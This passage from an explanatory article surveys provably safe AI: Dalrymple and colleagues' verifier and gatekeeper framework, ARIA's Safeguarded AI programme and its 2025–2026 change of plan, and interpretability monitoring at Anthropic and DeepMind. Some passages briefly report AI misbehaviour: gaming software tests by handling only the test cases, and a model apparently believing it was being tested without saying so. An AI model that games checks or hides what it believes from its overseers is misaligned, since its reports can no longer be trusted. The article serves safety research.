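| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
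| Specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logic, with neural networks for some of the concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 4: a program that automatically searches for failures | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read and check |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. They also suggest monitoring the system in use, in case the world model is wrong, and having a backup controller ready, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

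Tegmark and Omohundro made a similar proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), and both later co-wrote the paper with Dalrymple. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the 2023 proposal as extending the proofs to the hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of their chips. It would start with simple devices, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to safely controlled artificial general intelligence, whereas the joint paper recommends it as one of several complementary approaches.

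### Where logic and neural networks come in

A probabilistic program can serve as the world model. Like the ProbLog alarm program, it states its assumptions in a form people can read. Engineers can write such models by hand for controlled settings. For more complicated settings, Dalrymple and colleagues propose having language models write the programs and experts audit them. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty.

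Level 4 of the specification is the closest match to DeepProbLog: a logical formula whose concepts can come from neural networks. An engineer could write a rule about pedestrians without defining pedestrians in terms of pixels, though a reasoning shortcut would undermine the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this design below specifications that people have audited in full, so they seem to regard neural predicates as a useful compromise rather than the goal.

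For the verifier, they recommend splitting a proof about a whole system into smaller proofs about its components. They report, without giving figures, that modular and more interpretable abstractions of neural networks have been easier for verification tools to analyse. This supports the idea that readable structure helps verification.

The AI that proposes the actions can be an unreadable neural network rather than a neurosymbolic system, as long as the verifier checks its proposals before they take effect, much as a shield does. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a readable world model may be much easier to build than a readable decision-maker. The rules of chess, for instance, are far simpler than a strategy for playing chess well.

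These ideas resemble the work at KU Leuven, but there is no sign of a direct connection. None of the 17 authors lists a Belgian affiliation, and the paper cites neither ProbLog nor DeepProbLog. Its example of neural networks inside logic is the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, a 2019 system for answering questions about pictures.

### ARIA's programme and its change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme for developing this approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan consisted of mathematical tools, an £18 million machine-learning project, and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. It aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act in the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

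ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 were still active in August 2026. Several study the mathematics of probability and logic, including one on a logic for verified machine learning. ARIA also chose six teams to study law, governance and how to combine people's preferences about risk. ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million to between three and six teams for the software platform and its user interfaces. Nine teams across the UK worked on applications, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

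No Flemish university appears among the theory projects or the teams on law and governance, although ARIA funded theorists in Pisa and Tallinn. The only Belgian participant in these groups is the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank whose project is about how to govern organisations that do advanced AI research.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning project and moved its £18 million to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the project was meant to develop. He thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would be worth funding.

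Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a revised plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA also dropped the second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. ARIA planned eight-week sprints in its call for this work, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, so that teams could keep adjusting their ambitions as AI improves.

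This is a sensible response to events, but it postpones the most informative test of the original idea, because success in cybersecurity would not show whether anyone can model a hospital or a city street well enough for a guarantee. Software is the easiest place to apply formal proof. About a decade ago, HACMS, an American military research programme, showed that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter.

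### Can anyone model the world and define harm?

An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets the specification in the model, then it should be safe for *n* steps with probability at least

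(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in 10,000, this gives about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A system that runs for a long time therefore needs an extremely accurate model, and someone has to know how accurate the model is.

They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need one. But that model might exist only as numbers inside a neural network, where nobody could audit it. Their best reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

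People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, so they suggest proving safety for a range of possible behaviour. This can make the system too cautious to be useful. For example, a car may have to stay parked to be provably safe if the model assumes that any pedestrian could jump into the road at any moment.

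Ben Goertzel, a long-time researcher on general AI, is even more sceptical. In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he says that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that any provably safe design would probably need an infeasible amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection about physics by restricting proofs to conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. That seems adequate, since new physics is a much smaller risk for a self-driving car than an unexpected cyclist.

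Harm is also difficult to define. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action harms someone if its outcome is worse than a default and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose outcomes for a patient run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with a default of 0.8. An AI recommends a drug that leads to 0.5, when another drug would have led to 0.9. The recommendation was harmful under this definition, but it would not have been if no treatment could have achieved more than 0.5.

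The answer depends heavily on the default. With a default of 0.4, the first recommendation would not count as harmful either. Ammann's plan suggests comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. That may suit a medical adviser, but for the controller of a car at full speed, doing nothing is so dangerous that almost any action would look acceptable.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying their definition in a realistic model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly". They reply that other approaches also need a formal statement of what the AI should aim for, and that narrower specifications are already useful. For example, a specification can forbid a DNA synthesiser from making any of a list of known pathogens without defining harm in general.

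### What cheaper proofs change

Critics can also object that proofs don't scale. Verifying even simple software has traditionally taken a lot of expert labour. Computing time can also rise steeply; the Pacman shield, for example, needed 27 seconds to look four steps ahead. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues replied that AI could take over much of the expert labour.

AI has begun to help with proofs in mathematics. Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, trained an AI system to write computer-checkable proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school pupils. ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects are meant to find out whether AI can also help prove industrial software secure, which is still an open question.

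Nobody has to trust an AI that writes proofs, because a small separate program can check the finished proof. Dalrymple and colleagues say such a checker takes a few hundred lines of code. An AI can cheat on software tests by handling only the test cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

But a theorem is far easier to specify than a harmless system. Mathematicians have exact definitions of the objects in a theorem, such as prime numbers, and the theorem doesn't depend on weather, sensors or people. Even a small program is harder to specify. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. To prove a hospital robot harmless, engineers would need a specification of harm, a model of the hospital, and evidence that the proof applies to the robot as built.

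Making proofs easier to produce therefore weakens the objection about scale but has little effect on the other two. Ammann makes a similar point, that trust then comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. People will have to read these carefully, which is a good reason to write them in a language they can understand.

Ammann concedes that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable, and suggests using certificates instead. One kind, the Lyapunov function, assigns every state of a system a number that must fall at each step until the system comes to rest. For example, if a disturbance *x* halves at every step, *x*² falls to a quarter of its previous value, which proves that the disturbance dies out. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a simpler program can check it. For complicated systems, though, the function may itself be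 a neural network, and checking it is then subject to the limits of today's network verifiers.

### Reading the network instead

Other researchers leave the model purely neural and try to work out what happens inside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, long aimed for a complete account of its models' mechanisms, but this has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model by inspecting its internal activity.

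The need for such tools is growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a language model's internal activity into text. The tool starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn the original model's internal numbers into text, and the other learns to reconstruct the numbers from that text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the numbers.

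However, training does not directly reward texts that are readable or faithful. The two copies could end up using wording that works for them but misleads people, much as a network can swap 0 and 1 and still get its answers right. Even so, the texts became more informative during training. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

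*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment.

Cammarata is less pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had come to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model made sense. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data.

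He presents this as a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still far from explaining a whole model's behaviour. If he is right, neurosymbolic models would also benefit, because engineers could inspect the network that outputs "red light" to see whether it responds to pedestrians, which they can't learn from the rules alone.
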